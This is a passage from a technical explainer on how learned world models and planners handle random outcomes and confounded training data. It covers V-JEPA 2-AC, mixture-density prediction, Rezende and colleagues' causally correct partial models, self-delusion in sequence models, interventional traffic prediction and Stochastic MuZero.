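The planner sees only the first term, so it underestimates the expected distance. As in the control problems with noise, this can change the decision only if the second term differs between plans, because some have more widely scattered outcomes than others. (Real rollouts may not reach even the true average, since each prediction after the first starts from an earlier prediction.)

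*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a model that predicts a single point. Its encoder learned from video and then stayed fixed, while a separate predictor learned the effects of actions from under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The predictor minimises absolute error, so when several futures are possible it tends towards a median. The developers tested the model on real robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and it picked up the cup and put it in the right place in 80%. Octo, a robot policy that imitates demonstrations, succeeded in 15%, 0% and 15% of attempts at the same tasks.

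V-JEPA 2-AC also did better than a planner that used Cosmos, a video generator that can produce different futures from the same starting point. In one laboratory, V-JEPA 2-AC moved the cup successfully in 80% of attempts, while the Cosmos planner never succeeded. But planning each action took 4 minutes with Cosmos, using only 80 candidates per round, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC using 800. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether deterministic prediction itself helped or hurt. The tasks included missed grasps and other ordinary disturbances, but no experiment made the same action lead to clearly different outcomes.

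The model's accuracy can also decline over longer plans. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2-AC on 2,958 recorded episodes from a different robot. The model favoured the robot's actual actions at one step ahead, but was close to chance at ten steps. Averaging over possible futures could cause this decline, but so could model errors that accumulate from step to step, especially on an unfamiliar robot. The test used only recordings, so it did not measure how well the robot would have performed.

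*RoboJEPA* (2026) extended the approach to a predictor with 8 billion parameters. It again chose the action sequence whose predicted latent states came closest to the goal. A larger predictor can reduce model error, but it still can't represent two separate futures if it outputs only one point.

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel predict a single next latent state and minimise squared error, which trains them to predict the mean. In *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 94% on Push-T, a block-pushing task, to 32% on a version in which gravity constantly pulls the block in one direction. Gravity acts the same way every time, so one prediction per action should be enough, and chance can't explain the drop. Adding examples in which the agent did nothing, until they made up 30% of the training data, did not help, and success was 30%. Training the models to separate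 what the action causes from what would happen anyway raised average success over three tasks with steady forces like this by 13.1 percentage points for LeWorldModel and 10.2 for DINO-WM.

Another failure came from the planner's measure of distance. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied a reproduction of LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, where an agent moves between two rooms through a door. Planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. The model still predicted well at 75 steps, with only 19% of the error that came from assuming nothing moved. But the squared distance between latent states stopped growing at about 80 units of real distance and shrank beyond about 120, so the planner could score moving away from the goal as progress. Replacing this measure with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal, while leaving the model unchanged,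 raised success on the distant goals to 98%. The study covers one environment, with one training run per model.

Accurate predictions did not guarantee good plans in these experiments. Of the models Singh compared, the one with the smallest one-step error reached 26% of the distant goals, while the one with the largest reached 80%. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in three tasks, including TwoRoom and Push-T. They trained a small network to work out which action caused the change between two encoded observations. The network's accuracy was a much better guide to planning success than the prediction error was, so a result like the one in DeepMind Lab can't replace a test of decisions.

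### TD-MPC2 and codebook models

TD-MPC2 also minimises the squared error of its predicted latent state, so it predicts a single point that tends towards the mean. Its developers tested it on simulated control benchmarks, where repeating the same action in the same state nearly always gives the same result. Its good scores there show that a deterministic latent model can support good decisions when the physics is nearly deterministic.

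Codebook models replace the free-form latent vector with entries from a finite list. A network can then learn by classification, assigning a probability to each possible next code, so "left" and "right" remain separate possibilities. The planner must also keep them separate, because averaging the codes by probability again gives a point between them. Ozair and colleagues tested such a model in an environment where the next view was random, but they measured only its predictions there. Codebook models for continuous control have mostly been tested on the same kind of simulated tasks as TD-MPC2, so an advantage there may come from easier training rather than better handling of randomness.

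In near-deterministic tasks, the average future is almost the same as the real one. A model that averages outcomes should do well there, but its success doesn't show how much it would overestimate a plan if, say, the block slipped one time in three. To measure that, experimenters would need to add randomness of a known size, keep everything else the same, and record both the predicted and the actual cost of each plan. Success rates alone wouldn't be enough, because they leave out the planner's predictions. It is also unclear where a large encoder would place the average of two very different scenes, and whether a planner would favor that point.

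### A direct test with branching futures

*VJEPA* instead uses a predictor that outputs a probability distribution over latent states. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, researchers had verified this approach only in theory and in toy experiments by August 2026. Huang's MDN-VJEPA, from October 2026, develops the approach with a mixture density network. The network predicts several bell curves, each with its own centre, spread and probability, so one can represent "left" and another "right".

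Huang first compared predictions of a point that a hidden random event sent to one of two places. The energy distance between the predicted and true distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.87 for a deterministic model, 0.19 for a single bell curve and 0.002 for the mixture. A single bell curve did as well as the mixture when the two places were so close together that ordinary noise blurred them, so representing futures separately helps only when they differ by more than the noise.

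In Huang's second experiment, a simulated robot had to pass an obstacle, and the same action from the same state could take it above or below the obstacle. One planner scored each action by the cost of the average of the mixture model's predicted trajectories, as a planner with a well-trained squared-error model would. Another used the same mixture model but computed the cost of each predicted trajectory and averaged those costs.

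| What the planner used | Success | Path length | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trajectory from the mixture | 44.37% | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| All futures from the same mixture | 99.75% | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| All futures from a single bell curve | 100.00% | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| A short list of weighted trajectories | 93.99% | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| The true probabilities | 99.82% | 1.16 | 1.18 |

The first two rows use the same model, so better predictions can't explain the difference. The numbers are consistent with a cost equal to the path length plus 8 per collision. In an example that Huang plotted, the average trajectory cleared the obstacle, but one of the two real routes hit it. If the planner's other choices looked equally safe, its predicted cost was at most about 1.2, while the actual cost was 5.65.

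The single bell curve made the planner too cautious instead. It spread probability over the space between the two routes, so the planner took detours about 25% longer than necessary to avoid collisions that were not going to happen.

Huang's benchmark isolates the effect of averaging on decisions, but it is small and synthetic. The models worked directly with the robot's trajectory and had no learned image encoder, so the size of the effect in a system like V-JEPA 2-AC is unknown.

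Getting the probabilities right at each moment is also not enough when a prediction covers several moments. In a third experiment, Huang used short videos of an object that could turn upwards, turn downwards or carry on straight. One model predicted the correct mixture of the three futures for each frame but sampled each frame independently. In 99.6% of its sampled videos, the object switched between futures at least once. When the model instead chose one future at the start and kept to it, the switching disappeared, and its samples still covered all three futures in every frame.

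## How can a model that fits its data perfectly still credit the agent with luck?

In the pedestrian example, a value function trained on recorded drives would learn that passing on the left is worth −45 on average only if the drivers picked a side without knowing which way the pedestrian would step. Suppose instead that they could see the pedestrian lean and steered the other way. Almost all of their passes on the left then ended safely, so passing on the left is worth close to 10 in the data. A model that sees the road but not the lean will learn that value. A car that plans with this model can't see the lean either, so it will still earn −45 on average if it always passes on the left. The model averages the recorded outcomes correctly, but the drivers chose when to pass on the left using information the model lacks.

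### A bear in the forest

Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, traced this error to what they call partial models, which leave out some of the observations that the agent acts on. The simplest kind receives only the agent's starting state and a list of actions. It updates its internal state from each action without predicting what the agent sees in between, which saves a lot of computation when the observations are images. MuZero's dynamics function works the same way.

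In one example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. It sees which bear it has met, then hugs it or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running gives 0. The agent's best policy in the forest is to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, which gives an average reward of 0.5, so it should stay at home.

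Suppose the agent's past behaviour was good but imperfect. In 1,000 forest visits, it met 500 teddies and hugged 450 of them, and met 500 grizzlies and hugged 50. Those 500 hugs gave a total reward of $450 - 25 = 425$, or 0.85 each. A partial model trained on these visits does not take the bear as an input, so it predicts 0.85 for the sequence "forest, hug" and 0 for "forest, run". The planner chooses the forest because 0.85 is more than the 0.6 for staying at home. If the agent carries out the sequence blindly, it gets 0.25 on average. If it looks at the bear and plans again, it can average 0.5, but by then it can no longer get the 0.6.

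No test on held-out data from the same behaviour would reveal a problem, because hugs there would again pay 0.85 on average. The model would also predict the behaviour's overall result correctly. Half of the visits end in a hug and half in running, so the forecast is $0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.425$, which is what the old behaviour earned there. The forecast fails only when a planner picks the hug for reasons other than those that led to the hugs in the data. Even an agent that knew the bear in advance could earn only 0.5 on average in the forest, so the forecast of 0.85 for a hug is more optimistic than the average forecast from planning against one fair draw of the bear.

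### Observing an action and choosing it

The two predictions differ by one factor. Let $s_1$ be the bear, $a_0$ the decision to visit the forest, $a_1$ the decision to hug, $r_2$ the reward and $\pi$ the behaviour policy:

$$\text{observational:} \quad p(r_2 \mid s_0, a_0, a_1) = \sum_{s_1} p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\, \frac{\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'} p(s_1' \mid s_0, a_0)\, \pi(a_1 \mid s_1')}\; p(r_2 \mid s_1, a_1)$$

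$$\text{interventional:} \quad p(r_2 \mid s_0, do(a_0), do(a_1)) = \sum_{s_1} p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\; p(r_2 \mid s_1, a_1)$$

The *do* notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks an action that the agent sets without regard to anything the formula leaves out, in this case the bear. A partial model learns the observational formula, which describes what usually followed when the agent chose to hug under its old behaviour. To predict the reward from a fixed sequence of actions, a planner needs the interventional formula.

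The fraction in the observational formula reweights the bears by how strongly the old behaviour favoured hugging them. For a teddy it is $0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8$ and for a grizzly $0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2$, so the model counts teddies nine times as heavily as grizzlies. The bear is a confounder: it influenced both the recorded action and the reward, and the model doesn't see it. Subtracting the interventional average from the observational one gives the size of the error:

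$$\text{overestimate} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(\pi(a_1 \mid s_1),\; r(s_1, a_1)\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\big]}$$

The covariance is positive when the behaviour policy chose the action more often in states where the action's reward was higher. In the forest, the covariance is 0.3 and the average probability of a hug is 0.5, so the overestimate is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, the gap between 0.85 and 0.25. There would be no error if the policy ignored the bear or if the forest always held the same bear. The error grows with the skill of the behaviour policy, so recordings of a competent agent can mislead a planner more than recordings of a clumsy one. Rezende and colleagues give a medical version, in which a model could learn that leaving hospital makes patients more likely to be healthy.

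Random exploration reduces the error slowly. Suppose the old behaviour was perfect except that it took a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. The model then predicts $1 - 0.75\varepsilon$ for "forest, hug", and the planner stays at home only if more than 53% of the recorded actions were random. An agent that acts at random that often may never reach the interesting parts of a complicated environment.

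### Conditioning on the intended action

Rezende and colleagues' correction uses the exploration noise that most learning agents already have. Such an agent chooses an intended action $z$, carries it out with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, and otherwise takes a random action. The corrected model receives both $z$ and the executed action, and it also learns to predict the next intended action.

Take the same behaviour as before and treat its 90% and 10% as the rates at which the agent intends a hug. Half of the time it intends to hug, and in those cases the bear is a teddy 90% of the time. Whether it then really hugs depends on the exploration noise, which has nothing to do with the bear, so the executed action carries no further information about it. The model therefore learns an honest average for every combination:

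| Intention on meeting the bear | Chance of a teddy | Reward if the agent hugs | Reward if it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 90% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | 10% | −0.35 | 0 |

The planner may choose the executed action but not the intention, which depends on what the environment shows. It therefore averages over intentions and maximises over actions inside that average:

$$\sum_{z} p(z \mid s_0, a_0)\, \max_{a_1} \mathbb{E}\big[r_2 \mid s_0, a_0, z, a_1\big] = 0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.425$$

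This is less than 0.6, so the agent stays at home. If the planner hugged regardless of the intention, the same table would give $0.5 \times 0.85 - 0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.25$, the correct value of the fixed sequence. Statisticians call this calculation a backdoor adjustment. It works because the bear can influence the executed action only through the intention. An agent's designers can guarantee that because they know every step between what the agent sees and what it does.

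The intention is a noisy report about the bear, so the quality of the corrected estimate depends on how much the old behaviour gave away:

| Share of teddies and grizzlies the old behaviour meant to hug | What it earned in the forest | Uncorrected prediction for "forest, hug" | Corrected value of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
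| 50% and 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% and 90% | −0.175 | −0.35 | 0.425 |
| 0% and 100% | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

These figures leave out exploration noise, which would pull the first two columns towards the results for random behaviour but would not change the corrected value. Very bad behaviour is as informative as very good behaviour, because the planner can do the opposite of what the agent intended. The corrected value is never more than the agent can really earn, but it can be less than the best possible 0.5 because the planner has access to the agent's intention and not to the bear itself. Rezende and colleagues suggest retraining the model on data from the improved policy.

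The intended action is one candidate for $z$. All of the policy's action probabilities together contain more information about the situation, and the agent's whole internal state contains more still, but the model must then learn to predict something larger and more complicated. A single intended action is easy to predict and gives the search tree few branches. Predicting every observation and feeding it back into the model would also remove the confounding, but it would require generating images at each step, and the simulations would vary a lot because of details irrelevant to the reward.

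The correction requires someone to record $z$ while the agent is collecting data, or at least to record the policy's probabilities, from which a program can later sample a plausible intention given the executed action. Logs of human drivers contain neither. The data must also include every action after every intention, otherwise the model can't learn, for example, what happens when the agent meant to run but hugged instead. The corrected model can only evaluate policies that react to the starting state, earlier actions and intentions, so planning with policies that react to anything else requires new data.

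### Tests in small games and a 3D maze

Rezende and colleagues began by calculating exactly what the corrected and uncorrected models would predict after perfectly learning the data from each of 500 random behaviour policies for the forest. The uncorrected model's estimates rose as the policies improved, to well above the value any policy can achieve in the forest, and for bad policies they fell below the corrected model's estimates. When staying at home was an option, the corrected model valued the problem at 0.6 for every behaviour policy.

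They then trained networks and used them with expectimax, a search that alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over chance outcomes. The uncorrected model misled the agent once the search reached depth 3, which covers the choice to visit, the chance outcome and the response to the bear. A shallower search relies on the value predicted straight after the first action, which the network learns correctly because the agent made that choice in a state the model has access to. The confounding begins with the second action. MuZero's tree search was affected less, partly because it keeps using that first, correct value.

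Another experiment trained a policy entirely inside the model. The recorded agent went to the forest half of the time and, once there, acted optimally with probability 0.9, as in the worked example. Across 50 runs, the uncorrected model predicted a return above 0.6 for the policy trained in it, but the policy earned less. For the policy trained in the corrected model, the predicted and actual returns were both 0.6.

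Rezende and colleagues used MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game in which ghosts move at random times, to test whether the problem extends beyond a puzzle designed to show it. They trained every model on games played by the same pretrained agent to rule out differences in exploration. The uncorrected model led to visibly lower scores under both expectimax and tree search, while tree search with the corrected model found a much better policy than the one that had supplied the data. This is the paper's best evidence that confounding harms decisions outside a purpose-built example, though the game is still simple.

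The last test covered only predictions. In a 3D T-shaped maze, an agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to reach food, which the game places on either side at random. The model saw the first three frames, which don't show where the food is, and then generated the rest of the episode from the agent's real actions. The uncorrected model produced food far too often because a trained agent turns towards the food it sees, so in the data a left turn nearly always means food on the left. The corrected model, which used the policy's probabilities as $z$ and generated them itself, produced food about half the time, as it should.

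The correction broke down later in training. As the policy became more deterministic, it stopped producing the random actions the method requires, and the corrected model, too, began to generate too much food. Rezende and colleagues note that keeping some random exploration in the behaviour avoids this.

### Values for whole sequences of actions

The same mistake can occur without a model of the environment. Some agents learn a critic, a network that estimates the value of short, fixed sequences of actions called chunks. Trained on the forest data, such a critic would give the chunk "forest, hug" a value of 0.85. Li, Park and Levine (2025) explain in *Decoupled Q-Chunking* that this type of critic can't distinguish an unlikely, lucky success from one that a policy achieves reliably by reacting to events.

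They also worked out how much a planner can lose. Their condition, strong open-loop consistency, compares two distributions for every chunk in the data: the states that followed it in the recordings, and the states that would follow if an agent carried it out blindly. If these never differ by more than $\varepsilon_h$ in total variation distance, the learned policy falls short of the best possible value by at most

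$$3\,\varepsilon_h \cdot \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\gamma^h}$$

where $h$ is the length of a chunk and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the forest the distance is 0.4, because the recorded hugs met a teddy 90% of the time and blind hugs would meet one 50% of the time.

Consistency on average is much weaker than consistency for each chunk. Li and colleagues proved that even when the average discrepancy is tiny, the learned policy can lose almost half of the largest possible value. A rare chunk that succeeded by luck hardly affects the average, but maximising over chunks will select it. Their algorithm keeps the critic's long chunks but trains a policy that outputs only the first action or first few actions, so that the agent can react sooner. That wouldn't help the agent in the forest, where the first action is already the mistake.

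### Models that take their own actions as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies sequence models that learn from an expert's recorded actions and then act in the expert's place. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize. When the model itself has to choose, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that it contains the prize, although the correct probability is one half.

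Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and describe it as unrelated to the problem of "observational confounding". The two problems may differ only in emphasis, since Ortega and colleagues are concerned with a model that acts and then updates its beliefs on the action it has just produced. The wrong prediction for the boxes still has the same form as the observational formula for the forest, and the right prediction has the same form as the interventional formula, with the location of the prize in place of the bear.

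Repeated choices make the delusion worse. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model that imitates the expert without knowing the best machine should learn from the payouts. If it also treats its own choices as the expert's, playing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. Losing on it divides those odds by only $0.75/0.25 = 3$, so the odds double each time the model plays machine 3 and loses. In the three runs of 20 rounds they printed, the model settled on the wrong machine twice. When they counted only the payouts as evidence, and not the model's own choices, it had moved to the best machine by the end of all three runs.

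They apply the argument to language models, where the model writes some of the text in a conversation. If the model reads its own earlier sentence as if a well-informed person had written it, it treats the sentence as evidence that the claim is true. They imagine an ordering assistant that keeps telling a customer that cheeseburgers are on the menu, even after the customer has said that it's tacos, not cheeseburgers. The effect should be negligible when the observations already reveal most of what the expert knew, which is common in practice. It matters when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more of them. Asking such a model for a particular goal or return introduces the same error, because the request is also a choice made without the expert's knowledge.

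The remedy in *Shaking the foundations* is to let the model act during training and have an expert, who must be available to answer, show at each step what they would have done. With recordings alone, the method fails as soon as the model's action differs from the recorded one, because nobody knows whether another recording that starts with the new action had the same hidden circumstances. Ortega and colleagues say that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would not solve this, and they left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

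### Traffic models that know the plan in advance

A self-driving car needs to predict how other drivers will respond to its actions. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) proposed models for questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Such a model takes the car's whole future path as input and predicts the other drivers' paths. It is trained on recorded traffic, in which the car's path was itself a response to the other drivers.

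Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) simulate an example in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*. Two cars are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human drives at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human will arrive first and has the right of way. The robot car plans to accelerate hard and go first. In the simulated traffic that generated the predictions, a driver in the robot car's position would accelerate like this only if the other car was giving way. The acceleration is therefore evidence that the human yields, so the conditional prediction was that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot car carried out the plan in 10,000 simulated trials, the human sometimes didn't yield, and when they did, they started braking much later than predicted.

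The conditional model predicts how the human would drive if the human knew the robot car's plan in advance. Real drivers see only what the other car has done so far, so in an interventional prediction, the human's position after two seconds can depend on what the robot car does in those two seconds, but not on what it does in the next four.

Tang and colleagues used that requirement to test Trajectron++, a leading prediction model, on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. They divided the car's six-second path into three equal parts and measured how much each part contributed to the accuracy of predictions for the first two seconds, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. For average position error, the second and third parts each contributed about a third as much as the first, although both came after the period being predicted. Their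 influence came through a single input channel that gave the model a summary of the whole path, and blocking that channel reduced their contributions to almost exactly zero.

The leaky version of Trajectron++ matched or beat the repaired one on ordinary accuracy scores. Compared with a model that knew nothing about the car's path, both versions reduced the average position error by 6.9%. On a score for how much probability the model gives to what happened, the leaky version improved by 13.4% and the repaired one by 4.8%. Tang and colleagues argue that this bias is built into any test on recorded traffic, because the recorded car was also reacting to other drivers. Ranking models by accuracy alone will therefore favour those that exploit the leak. Tang and colleagues did not run Trajectron++ in a planner, so it is unknown how often the leak would cause a dangerous manoeuvre. They expect it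 to matter only in the small share of situations where drivers interact closely.

Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *MotionLM*, a Waymo model that predicts the movements of several road users one step at a time, so that each can react only to what the others have already done. Telling the model the self-driving car's path step by step improved its main accuracy score by 3.7%, and revealing the whole path at once improved it by 8.2%. Seff and colleagues attribute the larger gain mostly to predictions that make no sense as reactions. In their example, a self-driving car has stopped behind another car. In recorded traffic the car behind moves off when the one in front does, so a model that sees the whole plan to drive forward will predict that the car in front will also move, and that the plan is safe. Carrying out the plan would cause a rear-end collision.

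Predicting step by step keeps future information out of each prediction, but it doesn't remove every confounder. If the recorded driver braked because of something the sensors missed, the model will still associate the braking with whatever followed. Seff and colleagues do not claim that their model learns cause and effect.

### Learning from logs that nobody designed

Latent world models trained on recordings face the same difficulty. *Do-JEPA* (2026) includes a synthetic benchmark where the model with the lowest prediction error did not represent where in the scene an action takes effect. Some of these models are trained with whole objects hidden, but this doesn't help, because the targets still come from the recorded episode. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) extends the analysis to agents made of several interacting modules. A hidden factor that influences both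 a module's action and that action's result biases the prediction for that module, and the bias passes to the modules that depend on it.

According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* (2026), recordings are enough only if the model sees everything that influenced the recorded choices and the data cover the alternative actions that a planner will consider. These conditions can fail when the model sees only part of the situation. Researchers then have to measure the error directly by resetting the environment to the same state, carrying out different actions and comparing the results with the model's predictions. Models that learn from videos of people have an additional problem because the videos contain no recorded actions. Another network has to infer the actions from the images, which introduces its own errors, and the model has no access to what the person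 knew. Even resetting the environment is then generally not enough to establish what the model should have predicted for a given action.

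## What happened when MuZero faced dice, random tiles and an unseen opponent?

Recorded chess games are a convenient test for a planner that learns from logs, because the rules involve no chance and an experimenter can add uncertainty just by hiding the opponent. In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, Ozair and colleagues trained two versions of MuZero on the same human games. The two-player version learned from both sides' moves. The single-player version learned only from its own side's moves and treated the opponent as part of the environment, so the same move in the same position could lead to many different boards.

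### Chess with a hidden opponent

The agents trained only on recorded games, 2.5 million from a collection called Million Base and 960,000 between players rated above 2000 on FICS, an online chess server. They never played against themselves, and their networks learned to predict the recorded moves and each game's result.

Each trained agent then played 100 games as White and 100 as Black against Stockfish 10, a conventional chess engine with skill levels from 0 to 20. The main comparison used level 15. Stockfish had 15 seconds per move, and the agents ran 1,200 simulations per move.

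In the two-player version, the search tree alternates between the two sides, and at the opponent's nodes the search favors the replies that are worst for the agent. The single-player tree contains only the agent's own moves, with one latent state after each, so it has no nodes where an opponent's reply could refute the agent's plan.

The single-player version played much worse, and Ozair and colleagues call the drop catastrophic. A win rate measured over 200 games has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the match could detect only large differences, but this drop was large enough.

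More search made the single-player agent weaker, although it usually makes a chess program stronger. Ozair and colleagues ran the same networks with 1, 10, 100, 400, 800 and 1,200 simulations per move. With one simulation, the agent plays the move that its policy network rates most likely, which imitates a good human player who could see the whole board. With more simulations, its choice of move depends more on the predicted values and less on that imitation.

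Those values can be too high. Suppose the search considers attacking the enemy queen and then capturing it. In the recorded games where a player made both moves, the opponent had overlooked the threat, so the model learns a high value for the pair (the confounding from the bear example). A larger search compares more lines and is more likely to find one whose value depends on a blunder. Ozair and colleagues attribute the decline to the model not accounting for the opponent's unseen moves. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of confounding from the effect of leaving the opponent's replies out of the tree.

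They did rule out a shortage of training. Their own method has an extra training phase, so for fairness they also trained both MuZero versions for 600,000 steps instead of 200,000. The two-player agent improved slightly, but the single-player agent's win rate at 1,200 simulations fell against every level of Stockfish. If model error had been the main problem, the extra training should have reduced it.

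### A tree that branches over outcomes

*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* addresses this by adding nodes to the search tree for what the environment does. One network learns discrete codes for the possible outcomes. Its encoder compresses the game so far and the next position into a code, and its decoder must rebuild the next position from the game so far and that code. The game so far gives the decoder everything except the opponent's reply, so the code only needs to represent that reply.

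A second network, the transition model, then learns to make predictions along a path that alternates between actions and codes. After an action, it predicts a probability for every code and a value averaged over the possible replies. After a code, it predicts the agent's next move and the value for that particular reply.

Unlike the intentions in Rezende and colleagues' correction, the codes can be computed from logs of human games, because they come from the next position, which any game record contains. They work so well in chess partly because the next position shows exactly what the opponent did.

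During search, the action nodes work as in MuZero. At an outcome node, the search picks the code $k$ with the highest

$$\hat{Q}(s,k) + P(k \mid s)\,U(s,k)$$

where $P$ is the predicted probability of the code and $U$ is a bonus that shrinks each time the search visits that code. The designer chooses $\hat{Q}$. In the neutral setting it is 0, so the search visits outcomes roughly in proportion to their probabilities. In the adversarial setting it is $-Q(s,k)$, which steers the search towards outcomes that are bad for the agent. In the cooperative setting it is $+Q(s,k)$, which steers it towards good ones.

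An invented example shows how the settings differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The agent can set a trap, which wins if the opponent misses it and loses if the opponent sees it, or play a solid move worth 0.2 however the opponent replies. In the training games, 80% of human opponents missed the trap. The table gives the values each setting approaches as the number of simulations grows.

| Setting | Value of the trap | Value of the solid move | Agent plays | Average result if the opponent sees the trap 95% of the time |
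|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.2 | trap | −0.9 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.2 | solid move | 0.2 |
| Cooperative | 1 | 0.2 | trap | −0.9 |

The cooperative setting has the same flaw as the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan, because it lets the planner choose the environment's response. The neutral setting does not have this flaw. Its 0.6 is the correct average for the opponents in the data, but the setting fails here because the agent meets a different opponent.

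The experiment roughly matched this. With the adversarial setting, the single-player agent was as strong as the two-player MuZero, and the two had similar win rates when they played each other. With the neutral setting it was weaker, and more simulations did not seem to help. Ozair and colleagues explain that the neutral search averages over the behaviour of human players with a broad range of ratings, which can differ a lot from Stockfish's play, especially at high skill levels.

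The adversarial setting therefore won because the designers knew that a chess opponent wants the agent to lose, a fact the data did not contain. Dice rolls are not chosen to hurt the agent, so the neutral setting would be the right one for a dice game. The adversarial setting would plan for the worst roll every time, as in the "worst outcome" row of the two gambles.

In the neutral setting, $\hat{Q} = 0$, so the search visits the code with the largest $P/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of earlier visits to that code. Ozair and colleagues found that this worked better than independent random draws, because the visit counts match the predicted probabilities more closely. But small searches can miss rare outcomes. If one outcome has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, the search won't visit the rare one until its ninth or tenth pass through the node. Nine independent draws would include it 61%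 of the time.

### How Stochastic MuZero separates the move from the dice

Ozair and another member of that team, Ioannis Antonoglou, then worked on Stochastic MuZero, a version of MuZero that learns outcomes while it plays (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022, *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*). It splits every step in two at the afterstate, the situation after the agent acts but before the random event that follows. In backgammon, the afterstate is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls the dice. In 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid, it is the board after the slide and before a new tile appears.

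The representation function $h$ and the prediction function $f$ stay as they were in MuZero. Three functions replace the old dynamics function:

$$as = \varphi(s, a) \qquad\qquad \sigma,\, Q = \psi(as) \qquad\qquad s',\, r = g(as, c)$$

The function $\varphi$ turns a latent state and an action into a latent afterstate. From the afterstate, $\psi$ predicts a value $Q$ and a probability distribution $\sigma$ over the possible chance outcomes. Given the afterstate and one outcome $c$, the function $g$ returns the next latent state and the reward. Each network is still deterministic, and the randomness enters when the search draws $c$ from $\sigma$.

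Nobody tells the model what the outcomes are. During training, an encoder looks at the next observation and assigns it one code from a fixed list. The usual MuZero loss then gains three terms:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \Big[\, \ell^Q(z_{t+k}, Q_t^k) + \ell^\sigma(c_{t+k+1}, \sigma_t^k) + \beta\,\lVert c_{t+k+1} - c^e_{t+k+1} \rVert^2 \,\Big]$$

The first term trains the afterstate's value to match the target $z$ that MuZero uses. The second trains the predicted probabilities to match the code that occurred. The third pulls the encoder's raw output $c^e$ towards the nearest code on the list. Because there is no decoder, the code only has to help the other functions predict rewards, values and moves, not contain enough to rebuild the next observation. This keeps the model value-equivalent.

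The search tree alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes. At a decision node, the search chooses an action as MuZero does. At a chance node, it samples an outcome from $\sigma$, and the node's value is the average over all samples so far. The tree therefore averages over outcomes before it compares actions, as the Bellman equation requires. In the coin bet, the agent would take the sure payment. Because the agent's later choices come after the outcome in the tree, the search can also plan a different response to each outcome.

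The list of codes has to be long enough to name every possible random outcome. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), which DeepMind released, uses 32 codes for all experiments. A 2048 board has 16 cells and a new tile is either a 2 or a 4, so 32 codes are exactly enough to name every possible placement. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark with its own implementation of the algorithm, also sets the number of codes for 2048 by multiplying 16 by the number of possible new tiles.

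### Go, 2048 and backgammon

Antonoglou and colleagues tested Stochastic MuZero on Go, which has no randomness, and on two games with randomness. In Go, it was as strong as the original MuZero. According to Schrittwieser's 2022 blog post, which has the same title as the paper, the trained model used only one outcome per move in Go, although it had 32 codes to choose from.

The Go result also serves as a control for the extra capacity of Stochastic MuZero, which has more networks than MuZero. It played Go no better than MuZero, so its gains in the other games probably came from modelling chance.

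In 2048, every slide merges equal tiles and earns points, and then a new tile appears on a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1. The game ends when no slide is possible. Good players build up large tiles over thousands of moves, and one badly placed new tile can block them. Stochastic MuZero scored far higher than MuZero. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023) gives its average as about 510,000 points.

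Synced's *DeepMind & UCL's Stochastic MuZero Achieves SOTA Results in Complex Stochastic Environments* (2022) describes Stochastic MuZero's results as similar to or better than those of AlphaZero, which searches with the game's real rules. MuZero, Stochastic MuZero and AlphaZero share most of their search method and differ mainly in the model. If a learned model with chance nodes does as well as the exact rules, while a learned deterministic model does much worse, then learning the model can't have been the main cause of MuZero's poor results.

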